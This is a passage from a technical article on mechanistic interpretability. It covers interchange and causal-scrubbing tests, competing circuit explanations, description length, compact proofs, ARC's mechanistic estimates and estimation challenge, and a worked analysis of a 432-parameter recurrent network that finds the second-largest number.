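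1. Run the algorithm and the network on (0, 1). Both answer 1.
2. Run them on (1, 1) and record "both", which is true, and g₂, which is 1.
3. Run the algorithm on (0, 1) again, but set "both" to true. It now answers 0.
4. Run the network on (0, 1) again, but set g₂ to 1. The output is 1 − 2 = −1, so the network also answers 0.

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which gives 32 swaps. The algorithm and the network agree on all of them, so the accuracy is 100%.

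A different algorithm for the same task might check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either check succeeds. It always gives the right answer, but it does not describe this network. Both hidden units have the same values for (1, 0) as for (0, 1), so if a researcher copies either or both values into a run on (0, 0), the network's output is the same whichever of the two inputs they came from. But copying the algorithm's "only the first input" variable into that run gives 1 if it came from (1, 0) and 0 if it came from (0, 1). The algorithm therefore fails at least one swap, whichever hidden units are matched to its variables.

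Swaps also expose a unit that correlates perfectly with the target but has no effect on the output. Suppose a second hidden layer copies g₁ and g₂ and adds g₃ = ReLU(g₁ − 2g₂), while the output is still g₁ − 2g₂. Because g₃ equals the target on all four inputs, a researcher might propose that the network stores its answer there and then reads it out. If so, swapping in the value of g₃ from another input should produce that input's answer, but the output never changes. The predicted answer matches the output only when both inputs have the same answer, which happens in 8 of the 16 pairs, so g₃ has an interchange accuracy of 50% despite its correlation of 1 with the target.

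In larger networks, a variable may correspond to a combination of many units. Researchers often use gradient descent to search for it, but the search can be too flexible. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that any algorithm can map onto any network unless researchers restrict the form of the mapping, for example to linear directions. A swap may also activate a normally dormant pathway, so the network can respond as predicted for the wrong reason.

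In a related test called causal scrubbing, researchers state which property of the input matters to each unit, then replace the unit's activation with its value on a random input that shares this property. These swaps should leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so if performance drops, the unit must carry something the description leaves out.

In the exclusive-or network, suppose g₁ matters only through "either", meaning whether at least one input is 1. For the input (0, 1), we can then replace g₁'s activation with its activation on (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1), which is 1, 1 or 2. The output becomes 1 or 2, and the answer is still 1. The answers for the other inputs also stay the same, so accuracy remains 100%. But the mean squared error of the output rises from 0 to 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always outputting ½. The description therefore explains the network's yes-or-no answers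 but not its numerical output, which requires g₁ to count the ones.

### Many explanations that pass

Even when a description passes such tests, many competing descriptions may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check nearly every possible explanation. Their first example computed exclusive or (XOR) with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched for explanations in two ways.

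One search started with circuits. It tested every possible part of the network on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, it listed every way to describe the units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the recorded activations. It found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 descriptions each, or 45,543 in total.

The other search started with algorithms. The researchers wrote down two ways to compute exclusive or from simpler gates, then tried to match the gates to every possible group of units. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, and both algorithms had perfect matches in the same network.

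The number of explanations grew rapidly with network size. With two units per hidden layer, the search that started with circuits found a median of 38 explanations, and the search that started with algorithms found a median of 8. With five units, the medians were about 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their units, and none had exactly one description of a circuit. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

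Some of these rival explanations barely differ. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues list in full, a unit receives signals from two others, described as NAND (not both inputs are 1) and NOR (neither input is 1). The unit can be described either as the OR of the two signals or as a copy of the NAND signal. These descriptions would differ only if NOR were true and NAND false, which is impossible because two inputs that are both 0 cannot both be 1. The tasks also had only four combinations of inputs, apart from added noise, so there were few cases that could rule out an explanation. A richer task would rule out more explanations, but this does not remove the problem, since the search based on swaps also found several perfect matches.

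One response is to add criteria for choosing between explanations. A completeness criterion could rule out a circuit that omits units the full network relies on. Choosing the smallest circuit is less convincing. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for any it leaves out. Another option is to combine many different kinds of test, as neuroscientists do.

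The other reply is to accept several explanations, provided that each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations works well if they give the same predictions in every case that matters. If two predict different behaviour after a change to the network or on a new kind of input, researchers can run the experiment and reject at least one.

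### The rule behind the labels

An explanation can also fail by answering the wrong question, because the rule that produced the training labels may be quite different from the method the network uses to compute its answers. Two public challenges in 2023 showed this. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes how Casper trained two small networks on secret rules and asked people to recover the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges.

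The first network classified images of handwritten digits. The labeling rule compared each image with one reference picture by adding up the differences between their pixels. Images very similar to the picture or very different from it were labeled 1, and those in between were labeled 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that late units in the network detected either the picture or its opposite. The network output 1 if either kind of unit was active and 0 otherwise. In this case the mechanism closely resembled the labeling rule, and causal scrubbing provided the strongest evidence for that mechanism.

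The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers (x, y) into two categories. The rule added and subtracted points according to several conditions, such as whether x² was less than 200√y, and included a term that depended on the remainder after dividing the whole-number part of x^1.5 by 8. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn showed that the embeddings of the two numbers accounted for nearly all of the network's computation, that the feed-forward layer computed a simple function, and that attention contributed very little. They did not find the rule, and argued that recovering it from the network was not practical.

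Casper accepted this as a solution, with reservations. He thought the network had learned to fill in labels from nearby examples rather than to follow a compact algorithm. If so, the network did not contain the original rule. The explanation also did not show why the network's mistakes were concentrated near the curved boundaries between categories.

People can also find a rule without knowing anything about the mechanism. Casper had published the comparison picture as a hint for the first challenge, and one person used it to work out the rule just by trying inputs and watching the outputs.

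### Description length

With so many possible explanations, researchers need a way to compare those that pass the same tests. Gauderis and colleagues proposed in May 2026 to judge explanations by their length as well as their faithfulness. They start with a principle from statistics called minimum description length, under which the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest total message:

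total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

The second part lists the corrections needed where the model is wrong. When explaining a network, the data is the network's behaviour and the model is the explanation. A short but inaccurate explanation needs many corrections, while a complete copy of the network needs none but is very long. Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest explanation that reaches a minimum level of faithfulness, rather than simply minimising the combined length of explanation and corrections.

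They also require the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct, within some tolerance, what each part of the network does. Otherwise, researchers could describe every part as "a mathematical function", which is short and true but explains nothing.

For a network that adds two numbers modulo 59, a table of the answers to all 3,481 pairs would take about 20,500 bits, at 5.9 bits per answer. The rule "add the numbers and subtract 59 if the result is 59 or more" replaces the table, but it describes only the behaviour, so it would fit any network that solves the task. A list of the frequency, phase and size of each of the 512 hidden units describes the mechanism and would take about 11,300 bits, at 2 bits for each frequency and 10 bits for each phase and size. The account in terms of waves and an approximate integral is far shorter, but its approximation has errors of 3% to 5%. Whether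 it is the better explanation depends on whether that much error is acceptable.

An explanation's length in bits does not measure how hard it is for a person to understand, so Gauderis and colleagues count the difficulty of interpreting the parts separately from the length of the structure's description. Splitting a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it shortens the description by at least as much as it adds to the difficulty of interpretation. This difficulty depends on the reader, so researchers have to assume that shorter descriptions tend to be easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues give reasons for expecting this but treat it as a conjecture. Their results are theoretical, and they leave practical methods for finding such explanations mostly to future work.

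### Listing every small contribution

When an output is the sum of many small contributions, a researcher can list them all. For the small network at the beginning, this list explains a mistake well. On the input (4, 1), the three units contribute 3, −6 and 0 to the score for yes minus the score for no, so the second unit outweighs the first and the network wrongly answers no. The researcher can also correctly predict from the list that removing the second unit would change the answer to yes.

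Together with the weights that produce each activation, the list covers every step from input to output, so it seems to satisfy the definition by Machamer and colleagues. But with 512 or 3,200 units, the list is too long for anyone to see how the contributions combine. Gauderis and colleagues count this as a drawback of describing a network by too many small parts.

A list of contributions for one input also has the same form whether the network is right or wrong. For 50 + 20 in the addition network, it would show that the contributions to the answer 11 have the largest total, but not why the correct answer should also have the largest total for another pair of numbers. The wave explanation does show why, because the waves for any pair all peak at the correct sum.

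Grouping a long list of neurons can make it more useful. Nikankin and colleagues grouped arithmetic neurons by the simple rules they found for them, and used those rules to predict on which prompts the model's accuracy would drop most when they removed a group. They could not have predicted this from a list of each neuron's contribution to one answer.

Some networks may have no explanation much shorter than the list. A network that fills in labels from nearby examples, as Casper suspected his transformer did, might need a separate explanation for each region of its inputs. The list would still show which units affect which answers, and a computer could use it to prove or estimate the network's accuracy, even if no person could follow every term.

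## Explanations that predict accuracy from the weights

Researchers who can explain why a network performs well should be able to calculate its accuracy from its weights, without testing it on a sample of inputs. An explanation can do well on the tests in the previous section and still fail this one, because it may name the right units and describe them correctly but leave out so many small effects that nobody could calculate the accuracy from it. Some researchers try to do this calculation with proofs, and others with estimates that carry no guarantee.

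### Compact proofs

Anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but there are often far too many inputs. Suppose a network must output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Suppose also that the weights show that each input number adds a fixed amount to the score of each answer, whatever the other three numbers are. This knowledge allows a much cheaper proof:

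1. Pick a possible maximum, such as 40, and a wrong answer, such as 35.
2. Find the number from 0 to 40 that most helps the wrong answer against the right one, and assume that it fills the three remaining places.
3. Check whether the right answer still has the higher score. If it beats every wrong answer in this way, the network must be right on every input whose largest number is 40.

Repeating this for every maximum takes at most 64³ comparisons, or about 262,000. The guaranteed accuracy may be lower than the true accuracy. If another answer outscores the right one in a single worst case, no input with that maximum counts toward the guaranteed accuracy, although the network may get most of them right.

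According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Gross and colleagues introduced such compact proofs in 2024 and used small transformers to map the trade-off between how close a bound is to the true performance and how much computation it takes to check. A better understanding of the network should improve one without worsening the other. Later work on networks that had learned group operations, which include modular addition, found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. The limits that Yip and colleagues proved for their addition networks are part of the same line of research.

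Small unexplained contributions can prevent a guarantee of accuracy, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5, and 100 other units each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs were random and independent, they would overturn the lead on fewer than one in a million inputs. But a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a loss of 10, so it can't guarantee the right answer. The worst-case error also grows with depth. If each layer can at most double an existing error and adds up to 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10.

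Researchers also had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single set of features to represent the activations of many layers. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the rest as error. In a small language model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% while reconstructing the activations almost as accurately, and to 80% with a reconstruction loss about 20% higher.

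With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the whole crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The errors were still too large to give any useful guarantee for the full model, and the bounds were informative only for single feed-forward layers.

### Mechanistic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, gives up the guarantee that a proof provides. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, an explanation of a trained model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss, that is, one deduced from the model's structure. ARC mostly works with the closely related measure of accuracy instead. In such an estimate, the 100 unexplained units above can be treated as independent until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. Their typical combined effect would then be estimated at 1, compared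 with the 10 that had to be assumed in the proof.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network with n yes-or-no inputs outputs 0 on average, but someone runs it on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1 by assuming that the other combinations behave the same way. A mechanistic method can count only the 100 tested combinations, which gives an average of 100/2ⁿ. To conclude that the average is 1, it needs a structural reason why the other combinations should also give 1.

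This restriction can help when the structure is known. Suppose a network fails only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from its structure that they are independent. The probability of failure is then 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, while observing the failure itself would take around 10¹⁸.

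ARC has two ways to judge an estimate. One compares its squared error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If V is the variance of the quantity being estimated over random inputs, N samples give an expected squared error of V/N. For a network that is right 98.5% of the time, V is 0.985 × 0.015, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.12 percentage points.

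The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it receives a suitable explanation at most about as long as the network's description. Intuitively, when an average differs from a simple prediction by more than chance allows, some structure must cause the difference, and the explanation can describe that structure. If part of the behaviour is effectively random, the method can use its computation to check those cases directly, as sampling would.

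The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by dividing the input into two parts. The first part is drawn at random after the explanation is fixed, and the method must estimate the average output over the second part. This average can be different for each value of the first part, so an explanation that lists one number is not enough.

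The other measure, surprise accounting, counts the coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ has k bits of surprise. If a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, the result has 20 bits of surprise for someone who expected it to guess. If an explanation shows that all 20 answers follow from five properties of the weights, each with an even chance of holding, the total falls to 5 bits.

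Like the description length in the previous section, the total surprise is the sum of two parts, the surprise in the explanation's own checks and the surprise that remains in the network's performance afterwards. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the weights. The explanation may contain coincidences up to that limit because training accounts for them.

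### A network with ten parameters

ARC tests these ideas on networks that must find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. For a sequence x₀, …, xₙ₋₁, the calculation is

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ), for t = 0, …, n − 1

logits = W_oh hₙ

Here hₜ is the list of hidden activations after the network has read t numbers. The matrix W_hi feeds in the new number, W_hh carries the old activations forward, and W_oh is the readout, which gives one score for each of the n positions. The network has no offsets, so with d hidden units it has d + d² + nd parameters. The input numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

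The smallest network has two hidden units and two inputs, so it has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network is right if Δ is positive whenever x₁ < x₀ and negative whenever x₁ > x₀.

Multiplying a ReLU unit's activation by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes nothing in the output. ARC uses this freedom to turn the two input weights into +1 and −1. Call the hidden units P and Q. After the first number, P = ReLU(x₀) and Q = ReLU(−x₀), so at most one of them is active. After the second number,

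P′ = ReLU(−u₁P + v₁Q + x₁)

Q′ = ReLU(v₂P − u₂Q − x₁)

Δ = qQ′ − pP′

In the trained network, p and q are positive, u₁ and u₂ lie between 0 and 1, and v₁ and v₂ are at least 1. There are then six regions, each with a linear formula for Δ.

| First number x₀ | Second number x₁ | Active at the end | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below u₁x₀ | Q′ | q(v₂x₀ − x₁) |
| Positive | Between u₁x₀ and v₂x₀ | Both | (pu₁ + qv₂)x₀ − (p + q)x₁ |
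| Positive | Above v₂x₀ | P′ | p(u₁x₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Below v₁x₀ | Q′ | q(u₂x₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Between v₁x₀ and u₂x₀ | Both | (pv₁ + qu₂)x₀ − (p + q)x₁ |
| Negative | Above u₂x₀ | P′ | p(v₁x₀ − x₁) |

The network is always right in the four regions where only one unit is active. In the first row, for example, x₁ is less than u₁x₀ and therefore less than x₀, so Δ should be positive. It is, because v₂x₀ is at least x₀. The other three cases work the same way.

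Mistakes are possible only in the two regions where both units are active, since these contain the line x₀ = x₁. In each, Δ has the form Ax₀ − Bx₁, and the network would be perfect if A and B were equal. In the trained network, A and B agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network switches its answer along the line x₁ = (A/B)x₀, which is tilted very slightly from x₀ = x₁.

The error rate follows from the size of this tilt. Near 45 degrees, changing a line's slope by 1/2,048 turns it by half that amount in radians, so the wrong answers in the two regions cover a total angle of 1/2,048 radians. All directions are equally likely for a pair of independent normal numbers, and a full circle has 2π radians. The error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC needed only a few operations to calculate it, while sampling would have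 taken tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The surprise comes from three kinds of checks:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 regions with one active unit | 4 |
| Agreement of the coefficients to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other 2 regions | 22 |
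| Total | 40 |

The accuracy itself adds almost no surprise, because the calculation is essentially exact. The four comparisons in the second row also follow from the four size checks in the first, by the formulas for the regions, so the total could be about 36 bits rather than 40. Most of the bits come from A and B being nearly equal, which training probably had to produce to make the network so accurate. ARC therefore considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that selected the weights, and is fairly comfortable calling the result a full understanding.

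The analysis also shows how to improve the network. Setting every u and v to 1 and the readout weights to +1 or −1 makes Δ equal to 2(x₀ − x₁) everywhere, so this handmade version is always right.

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. The checks would eventually contain more bits of surprise than the weights contain bits of information. ARC's next network has three inputs, four hidden units and 32 parameters, and is 98.5% accurate. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to treat similar regions together. They produced two estimates of its accuracy, using different amounts of computation, that were roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but are less sure than for the smaller one. Their handmade version is 99.99% accurate.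 They have no comparable estimate for the 432-parameter network, which has ten inputs and 16 hidden units.

### Wide networks with random weights

In trained networks, a mechanistic method has to find the structure that training produced. ARC has therefore also worked on networks with random weights, which have much less structure to find. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports a method that beats sampling when the layers are wide. (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are ordinary layered networks like the one at the beginning.)

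The method tracks the statistics of whole layers instead of individual inputs. If a first-layer unit receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs, the sum is also normal, with variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The mean of ReLU(z) for a normal z with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so the unit's average activation is 0.399. The formula gives this average without running the unit on any inputs, while an estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

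The second layer is harder because its inputs are sums of ReLU outputs, which are not exactly normal and may be correlated. The method therefore tracks cumulants, a family of statistics that starts with means, variances and covariances. Third cumulants describe how lopsided the distribution is, and higher ones describe finer departures from the normal shape. The method estimates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, and the final cumulants include the mean of the output.

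For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, sometimes reaching the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In theory, with the depth fixed, the arithmetic needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to the width n, compared with n² for sampling. The advantage was even larger for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, the method sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%, although N samples would probably not have included the event even once.

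These figures count arithmetic operations, and ARC notes that the programs often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised them for the hardware. The method also gets worse with depth, and it relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would ignore them. In the modular addition network, for example, training had spread the units' phases much more evenly than random draws would.

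Methods that use a model's internals did less well in an earlier experiment on trained networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton (2025), described small language models with one to four layers, for which ARC estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The best method based on internal activations beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for this. The activation-based method also started from samples.

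### The 2026 estimation challenge

ARC wanted better methods for deep random networks, so in May 2026 it started the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a platform for programming contests. Contestants write a program that takes a network's weights and estimates each unit's average activation within a fixed limit on arithmetic. AIcrowd compares the final-layer estimates with averages over very many runs of the network, and the scoring rewards low error and low computation. Contestants may use sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use it.

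That expectation did not hold in the first phase, whose networks had 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, though the organisers had not yet settled the final ranking. The second phase closes on 17 October 2026 and uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units. The organisers chose these dimensions to make cumulant-based methods more competitive.

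jamesrahenry, a participant who came 133rd of 311 in the first phase, describes how the successful sampling differed from simply drawing random inputs. The networks have no offsets, so doubling an input doubles every activation and only the input's direction needs sampling. Several teams used the same fixed set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly. In a separate comparison of sampling and analytic formulas, the two performed almost equally at the size used in the first phase. The depth at which sampling took the lead rose from about 24 layers at a width of 64 to more than 48 at a width of 1,024.

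*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), by another participant, measured what limited the accuracy of a sampling-free method. The paper states that Claude Opus 5 wrote its text. It reports a mean squared error of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the first phase's networks, while evenly spread sampling with the same amount of arithmetic reached 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. When the experimenters supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, the error of a closely related version fell to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. The formulas could therefore have beaten sampling if the statistics they received had been accurate. But tracking all the third cumulants exactly would have required 1.4 to 3.4 times the whole arithmetic budget.

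The wider networks of the second phase seem to have reversed the result. In *Everything we tried*, the participant 504aldo reports that analytic methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on the contest's score. Tracking only means and covariances gave a mean squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third cumulants reduced it to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and adding an approximation of the fourth that takes little compute halved that. These measurements come from one contestant, who drew them from logs written by a language model, though the errors are from the public leaderboard. They are consistent with ARC's theory that width favours mechanistic estimates.

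These results leave open whether the matching sampling principle is true. Sampling's lead in the first phase shows only that nobody had found a better mechanistic method for those networks. The success in the second phase applies to wide networks with random weights, whereas the 432-parameter network is narrow, trained and recurrent. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder even with random weights, because they reuse the same weights at every step, which can create structure by chance.

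### Can a correct prediction replace understanding?

A method can correctly predict a network's accuracy without helping anyone understand how the network works. In a wide random network, the method produces thousands of cumulants and a reliable average, but it does not explain what any unit is for. ARC accepts this and expects explanations of large networks to be formal objects, used only by an algorithm, that may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for such an object.

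He defends this definition by saying that it ties an explanation to something useful, and asks what an explanation is good for if it doesn't help anyone estimate what a network will do. But explanations have other uses. Researchers may want to correct a particular mistake, and they can't tell from a reliable error rate which weight to change. They may also want to explain a network's behaviour to someone who has to decide whether to rely on it. Gauderis and colleagues, by contrast, count the difficulty of interpreting an explanation's parts as a separate drawback.

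The calculation that predicts the error rate of ARC's small ten-parameter network also lets a person see exactly where the errors occur, why they occur and how to remove them. A similar analysis led to the handmade network with 99.99% accuracy. ARC's contest rewards understanding as well as accurate prediction. Besides the prizes for the best scores, ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* describe one for the method that ARC judges to most improve understanding of the estimation problem.

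Predicting accuracy is therefore more useful for identifying a bad explanation than for confirming a good one. If researchers cannot estimate a network's accuracy reasonably well from their explanation of it, the explanation is missing something that matters to performance, however convincingly it describes individual units. Even when the estimate is good, a person may not understand how the network works. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

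## A worked case: a recurrent network with 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC published a network that it can partly explain but whose accuracy it cannot yet estimate well from the weights. The network reads ten numbers one at a time and has to give the position of the second largest. It is right 95.3% of the time on sequences drawn from a normal distribution. Its 16 hidden units follow the same recurrent equations as the ten-parameter network. They have 16 weights for the new number and 16 × 16 = 256 for their previous activations. The readout has another 10 × 16 = 160 weights, so the total is 432.

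ARC argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily do tasks like this one, so ARC considers fully understanding such small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models.

ARC checked every region of inputs for the ten-parameter network. Here, 16 units over ten steps allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns of activity, which is too many to check, so ARC looked for units with weights simple enough to interpret.

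### Five readable neurons

After rescaling the units, ARC found five neurons whose incoming weights are nearly all close to 1, −1 or 0. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14 units. If n₂ and n₄ are their activations before a step and x is the new number, then approximately

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Both start at 0. Suppose the first three numbers are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3.

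1. After 0.5, the pair (n₂, n₄) is (0, 0.5).
2. When 1.2 arrives, neuron 2 takes the old sum, 0.5, and neuron 4 becomes 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7.
3. When 0.3 arrives, neuron 2 becomes 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. Neuron 4 would be 0.3 − 1.2, which is negative, so it becomes 0.

At each step, the two activations add up to the largest number so far, which is 0.5, then 1.2, then 1.2 again. Neuron 2 holds the maximum of all the numbers before the newest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds that maximum. Neither neuron registers negative numbers.

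Three more neurons build on this pair:

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

With 0.8 as a fourth number, the formulas give:

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Neuron 7 equals the largest number so far minus the newest one. Neuron 6 does the same subtraction, but its maximum leaves out the number just before the newest. After 0.3, for example, it leaves out 1.2 and equals 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Neuron 1 leaves out the number two steps before the newest. When 0.8 arrives, n₂ + n₄ is 1.2 and n₆ − n₇ is −0.7. Their sum is 0.5, the largest earlier number apart from 1.2. Subtracting 0.8 makes the total negative, so neuron 1 becomes 0. ARC calls such quantities leave-one-out maxima.

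The last row of the table suggests how they help with the task. The second-largest number, 0.8, arrived two steps after the largest, and neuron 1 is zero while neurons 6 and 7 are not. If 0.8 had arrived one step after the largest, neuron 6 would have been zero instead. The pattern of zeros therefore records how far apart the two largest numbers are.

The network has to keep this record until the end, because the final leave-one-out maxima do not determine the answer. For both (1.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1) and (1.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1), leaving out 1.2 gives a maximum of 0.8, and leaving out any other number gives 1.2. But the second-largest number, 0.8, is in position 2 in the first sequence and position 3 in the other.

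Neuron 2 also shows that a strong correlation can be of little use for predicting the output. If the neuron followed its formula exactly, its final value would be the largest of the first nine numbers, which is the largest of all ten in nine sequences out of ten. Its correlation would be about 0.93 with the largest number and about 0.63 with the second largest. But the target is a position, and neuron 2's correlation with whether any given position is the right answer would be at most about 0.03, so a readout that used only this neuron could do little better than guess.

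### The handmade network

ARC extended the idea to a network built by hand, which uses 22 hidden neurons to form all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. The formulas can't detect negative numbers, which might account for many of the remaining errors. The second largest of ten random numbers is negative in 11 of every 1,024 sequences, or about 1.1%. This is close to the network's error rate, though the match could be a coincidence.

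The handmade network shows that a network can do the task using leave-one-out maxima, but it does not explain the trained network. ARC lists three gaps in the explanation.

Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections. The five formulas cover the 85 weights that lead into the readable neurons and leave the other 347 unexplained, including the whole readout.

ARC also has no correspondence between most of the trained network's neurons and those of the handmade one. The neurons cannot all match one to one, because one network has 16 hidden neurons and the other has 22. The networks also make different mistakes. The trained network has an error rate of 4.7% and the handmade one has a rate of 1%, so the handmade network is right and the trained one wrong on at least 3.7% of all sequences.

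Finally, ARC has not dealt with the approximation error, which is more important in the more complex neurons. Small deviations can matter because the network applies the same weights at every step. If the two weights that carry the maximum forward in neuron 2 were 0.99 instead of 1, a first number of 1.5 would shrink to 1.37 over the nine remaining steps. An error of 0.13 could change some answers, because the second and third largest numbers are often that close.

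### Two attempts by readers

Two readers worked on the problem and shared their findings in comments on ARC's post and in linked notebooks. This work is informal and was not peer reviewed before posting.

One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and fitted a formula to the signal that each receives from the hidden units:

signal ≈ a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0)

Here M is the largest number so far, S is the second largest so far, and δ is how long ago the largest one arrived. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b, which change with δ. The fit had an R² of 0.992, and about 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

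ARC's formulas are special cases of this one. Neuron 6 receives M unless the largest number was the last one read, in which case it receives S (or 0 if S is negative). The fit extends this pattern to neuron 8, which ARC had not described. But the reader only partly understood how the weights produce the coefficients, had not examined most of the other neurons, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

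The other reader, Martin Keane, set all the inputs except the two largest to zero. The network's accuracy rose to 100% on these sequences, so its mistakes on ordinary sequences must depend on the eight smaller numbers, perhaps because the third largest is sometimes very close to the second.

Keane also found that almost every ablation greatly reduced accuracy, and concluded that the network uses all its neurons. The comment gives no figures and does not state the replacement value, so the effects of ablating different neurons are hard to compare.

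Several of Keane's observations fit ARC's formulas. Neuron 7 compares each new number with the running maximum. The neurons Keane calls comparators all drop to zero if the largest number arrives after the second largest. If the largest comes first, a different set of comparators drops to zero for each gap between the two numbers, as in the last row of the table above.

In a later comment, Keane proposed an answer to the question of position. The hidden activations follow a spiral over time, and the readout converts the angle on the spiral into scores for the ten positions. The main spiral has the same shape whichever of the two numbers comes first. A smaller component, about a quarter of the size, separates the two cases:

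offset = f(m) − f(s)

where m is the position of the largest number and s is the position of the second largest. Exchanging the two positions reverses the offset's sign. The offset raises the score of the second largest's position and lowers that of the largest.

ARC asked whether Keane could turn this argument into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. That would require deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The 0.93 figure for neuron 2 is a simple example, because it follows from an approximate reading of the weights and the known distribution of the inputs. Keane found the spiral, however, by running the network and looking at the activations.

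Keane then moved closer to what ARC had asked for. A ReLU unit is linear as long as it stays active or stays silent. So if it is known which units are active at every step, the matrices for those steps can be multiplied into a single matrix that maps the activations when the second of the two numbers arrives to the final activations. Keane reports that the pattern of active units is quite stable after a number arrives. Each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions has a different matrix.

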